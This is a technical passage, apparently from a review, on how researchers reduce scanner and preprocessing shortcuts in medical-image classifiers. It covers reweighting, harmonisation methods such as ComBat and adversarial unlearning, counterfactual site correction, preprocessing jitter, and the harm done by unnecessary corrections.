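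If collecting new scans isn't possible, researchers can give existing ones different weights. A scan with diagnosis $y$ from scanner $s$ gets the weight

$$w(y, s) = \frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y, s)}$$

which makes diagnosis and scanner independent in the weighted data. Suppose scanner A supplied 90 patients and 10 controls, and scanner B the reverse. The 180 scans from the common combinations get a weight of 0.56 each, and the 20 from the rare ones get a weight of 5. Half of the total weight then rests on 20 people. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 200 scans are worth only about 72 equally weighted ones. If scanner A had supplied no controls at all, no weighting could fix the problem.

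Rebalancing also works only for cues that someone has recorded. A group can balance scanners and still have more head motion among the patients.

### Harmonising scanners

Harmonisation tries to make scans from different scanners look or behave alike, but simple versions often fail. The brightness correction in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables* didn't make the sites harder to recognise, but it did make the frontal lobe and parts of the background less relevant in the saliency maps. A reviewer who saw only the maps might have thought the correction had worked.

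Other methods remove scanner information from the network's features instead of from the scans. *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* uses an adversarial approach to make the features uninformative about the scanner. The paper reports a negligible loss of performance on age prediction and outlining tissue types.

*HarmonyTM* removed scanner information from a Parkinson's classifier. Beforehand, the network's features predicted the scanner with 65% accuracy if it had been trained on pooled data, and 53% if it had been trained on the centres' data in a distributed way. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 30% for both, and the distributed network classified Parkinson's better than before. This is encouraging, because the classification evidently didn't depend on the information that was removed. But a drop in scanner recognition doesn't prove that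 the shortcut is gone, and the network would still have to pass a test at a new hospital.

Removing scanner information is risky if scanner and diagnosis are strongly associated. If 90% of patients were scanned on scanner A and 90% of controls on scanner B, the diagnosis alone predicts the scanner with 90% accuracy. A method that removes all scanner information from the features must then remove information about the diagnosis too. Researchers can avoid this by doing the removal on a balanced subset of scans, or on controls only.

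Statistical corrections such as ComBat often failed to help in the experiments by Kushol and colleagues, and they can also leak information about the test patients' diagnoses into the corrected scans. This can happen when researchers estimate the correction from all scans at once and supply each person's diagnosis so that the program preserves the effect of the disease. *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns against circular reasoning of this kind and mentions a newer method that builds ComBat into the training pipeline to prevent leakage.

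Some newer methods estimate what a person's data would have looked like at another site. *Improved multi-site Parkinson's disease classification using neuroimaging data with counterfactual inference* (2023) did this for measurements from 415 people at six sites. At a site not used for training, the resulting classifier had a weighted F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity, averaged over both classes) of 0.68 and beat one trained on the original measurements. Labelling everyone as a patient would score about 0.49 if the site had the same mix of people as the whole dataset.

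MIDAS describes a generative model from Wilms's group that works on whole scans. The model encodes a scan, changes the variable that represents the site and reconstructs the image. A reviewer could also use such a model to test a classifier, by comparing its scores on the original and altered scans. The test would be limited by how well the model separates site from anatomy.

### Changing the preprocessing

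A change in preprocessing can replace one cue with another, as when skull stripping moved the relevance from the scalp to the brain's edge. Researchers can instead make the cue unreliable. Suppose a program cuts 0.5 mm tighter around patients' brains than around controls', and the researchers move the edge of each mask in or out by a random amount of up to 2 mm each time they feed a scan to the network. The position of the cut alone would then predict the diagnosis with at most 56% accuracy. The random shifts would also hide some real atrophy at the brain's surface, so the network might miss more patients with early disease.

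Tinauer and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive a classifier is to changes in preprocessing before using it in a clinic. They also suggest replacing T1-weighted scans with quantitative MRI, in which each voxel has a physical value such as a relaxation time. This should reduce differences in brightness between scanners, but it doesn't remove the outline of the brain mask. In their study of quantitative R2\* maps, the network trained on skull-stripped images still seemed to respond to that outline.

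### The cost of an unnecessary repair

Corrections can harm a model that didn't need them. Viviano and colleagues also applied their five methods to data without an imbalance. For enlarged hearts, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63, though the results varied widely between retrained networks. For pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.65 with the adversarial method, 0.60 with ActDiff and 0.50 with shuffled backgrounds. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons made almost no difference in either task. A group that applies a strong correction because of one suspicious map could damage a sound classifier.

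Researchers can first try out a repair on artificial data. MIDAS describes a second project from Wilms's group, SIMBA, which generates synthetic brain scans with shortcuts that the researchers control. They know exactly what the shortcut is, so they can check whether a repair has removed it or only made it harder to detect.
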